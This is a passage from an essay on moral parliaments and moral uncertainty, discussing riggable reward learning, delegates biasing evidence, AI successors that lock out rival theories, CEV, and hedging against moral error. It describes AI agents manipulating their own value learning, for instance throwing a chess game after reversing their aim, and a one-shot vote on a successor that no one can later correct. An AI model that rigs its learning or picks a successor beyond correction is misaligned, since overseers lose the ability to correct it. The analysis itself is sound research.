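If an agent can predict how a course of study will change her values, she can choose her values by choosing what to study. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem in agents that act while still learning what to aim at. In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends, and will value that career. A banker gets a reward of 10 and a doctor gets 1. If the child knows that her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor, she asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

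A riggable process can make an agent do something that is worse by every standard she might adopt. Suppose asking her mother lowers the value of the outcome by 2 units, whatever the child ends up valuing. A future banker would get 10 if she had asked her father and 8 if she had asked her mother, and a future doctor would get 1 or −1, so asking her father is better by both standards. But the child asks her mother, because she compares the 8 she would get as a banker with the 1 she would get as a doctor.

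A process is unriggable if the agent's actions don't change what it can expect to value on average. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, it can reverse which side it will want to win, without changing the side it plays. Either way, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win. But if it reverses its aim, it can get what it wants by losing the game, which is much easier than winning.

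Armstrong and colleagues therefore describe a stronger condition: what the agent learns must depend only on facts it cannot control. If the child's parents always agree, asking either of them tells her what both think. Hänni and Popper likewise assume that nothing the agent does can change the moral truth. But the agent can affect which intuitions she has. A delegate who controlled her evenings could choose her books and friends to keep her credences where they were, or to raise them in the delegate's favour. To prevent this, the agent would have to stop the delegates from choosing her evidence, as well as from allocating seats.

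### Locking rivals out

Delegates could also vote to remove their rivals. Some researchers working on the parliamentary model considered an AI system that made decisions this way and was about to build a more powerful successor. The delegates could choose a successor that represented only some of their theories. Every delegate it represented would vote for it, so 51 delegates out of 100 could permanently exclude the other 49. The researchers found no voting system that reliably prevented this. A special rule for successors would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes, which they thought would be hard to write.

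One suggestion was to have the delegates promise never to support such proposals, and to do so before they knew which ones would come up. But a delegate who expected to exclude her rivals first might refuse.

Nash bargaining gives better protection, because it guarantees each theory a minimum gain that the other delegates can't take away. But the delegates can still agree to stop the agent from learning. Even if they have no say over seats, the two square-root delegates could put half the money into a permanent trust for each cause before the inquiry begins. Lloyd's rule cancels a contract between delegates when the agent changes her mind, but it can't recover money she has already given away.

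### Uncertainty about the rule itself

An agent may also be unsure whether a parliament is the right response to moral uncertainty. Under MEC, Kira should order the curry; under the favourite-theory rule, the pork pie; and under the favourite-option rule, the linguine. Suppose she gives these rules 50%, 30% and 20% credence. She could set up a higher parliament with delegates for the three rules. If it counts votes, she orders the curry. If it holds a lottery, she has an even chance of ordering something else. So she needs a rule for the higher parliament, and she may be unsure about that too.

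Adding levels helps only if all the rules the agent finds plausible eventually agree, and they may not. Plant notes that the delegates cannot be uncertain, because we have stipulated that each is sure of a theory. But the agent can still be unsure whether to use bargaining, MEC or the favourite-theory rule, and Plant leaves open whether bargaining helps with this. The doubt is realistic, since Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out bargaining and one version of MEC in detail and still couldn't decide between them. An agent may even be unsure whether to obey the expected utility axioms, which Harsanyi's theorem assumes.

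In the discussion of Dai's post, someone suggested that the question of how to handle moral uncertainty has no answer. If a person should do whatever an ideal version of herself would advise, that version would presumably know which moral theory was right and simply tell her to follow it. A commenter replied that even someone who can't understand decision theory can follow rules of thumb from people who do and who are on her side.

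This seems the best way to stop the regress. At some point the agent has to use a rule without justifying it by another rule. But if she later finds that her parliament wastes resources or fails to learn, she can replace it, although she won't have used the parliament's own procedure to judge that it failed.

### A parliament of possible selves

Another proposal fills the seats with versions of the agent instead of theories. Some philosophers hold that something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of her would advise her to pursue it. If she wants to drink from a glass that she thinks holds water, an adviser who knew it held bleach would tell her not to. The philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that a person's outlook changes over time, so she would have many such advisers, and they might disagree.

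*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author, responds by proposing a parliament drawn from simulated versions of a person. The versions start from different times in her life and develop in different ways, and some of them then vote and trade with one another. This combines their advice without picking out one version as the true adviser. It also avoids two of Sobel's other objections, which concern a single adviser who lives through many lives and has her memory wiped after each. It doesn't clearly avoid a fourth, that someone used to a near-perfect existence might judge the ordinary person better off dead.

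These delegates can learn and change their minds before they take their seats, unlike delegates for theories. But someone has to choose which versions of a person get seats. According to the proposal, if most of her possible lives would drive her mad, a random selection could fill the parliament with mad versions of her. The designer also decides what counts as good development. If the designer simulates only versions who spend years in a monastery, or only versions who study economics, that choice settles much of the result in advance.

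The proposal is part of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a project Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. CEV would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and use the answer to choose the goals of a very powerful AI system. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* discusses a version in which every person has a delegate and the delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build. Voting once avoids the circular preferences that separate votes can produce, but it also means that nobody can correct the choice later unless the delegates choose a successor that accepts correction. The parliament in this version is a way of choosing a fixed goal, and it ends after making that choice.

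### What an agent can hedge against

Lloyd, following MacAskill and colleagues, defines the appropriate choice under moral uncertainty as the one that would be rational for a morally conscientious person, someone who cares about doing right. So a moral parliament starts from the goal of doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. An agent with this goal can hedge against moral error, because if she mistakes a false theory for the true one, she is wrong about what her goal requires.

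An agent whose only final goal is to maximize happiness can't use a parliament to hedge against the possibility that happiness is the wrong thing to want, because by her standards wanting it wouldn't be a mistake. Suppose she gives 10% credence to the view that breaking a promise is wrong even when it increases happiness. She doesn't care about right and wrong as such, so she loses nothing by her own standards when she breaks such a promise, and a delegate for promise-keeping would only lead her to produce less happiness. She may still keep her promises because other people will reward her for it. She may also use a parliament for questions that her goal leaves open, such as whether insects can be happy or how to compare a mild pleasure with an intense one.

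The conscientious agent's hedge covers only the theories she has thought of and given some credence. If she never revises her starting credences, her list of theories or her bargaining rule, she is as fixed on them as the other agent is on happiness. She can do better by giving some credence to theories that nobody has described yet. She can't tell a delegate for such a theory what to ask for, but she can keep some resources unspent for it until she knows more.
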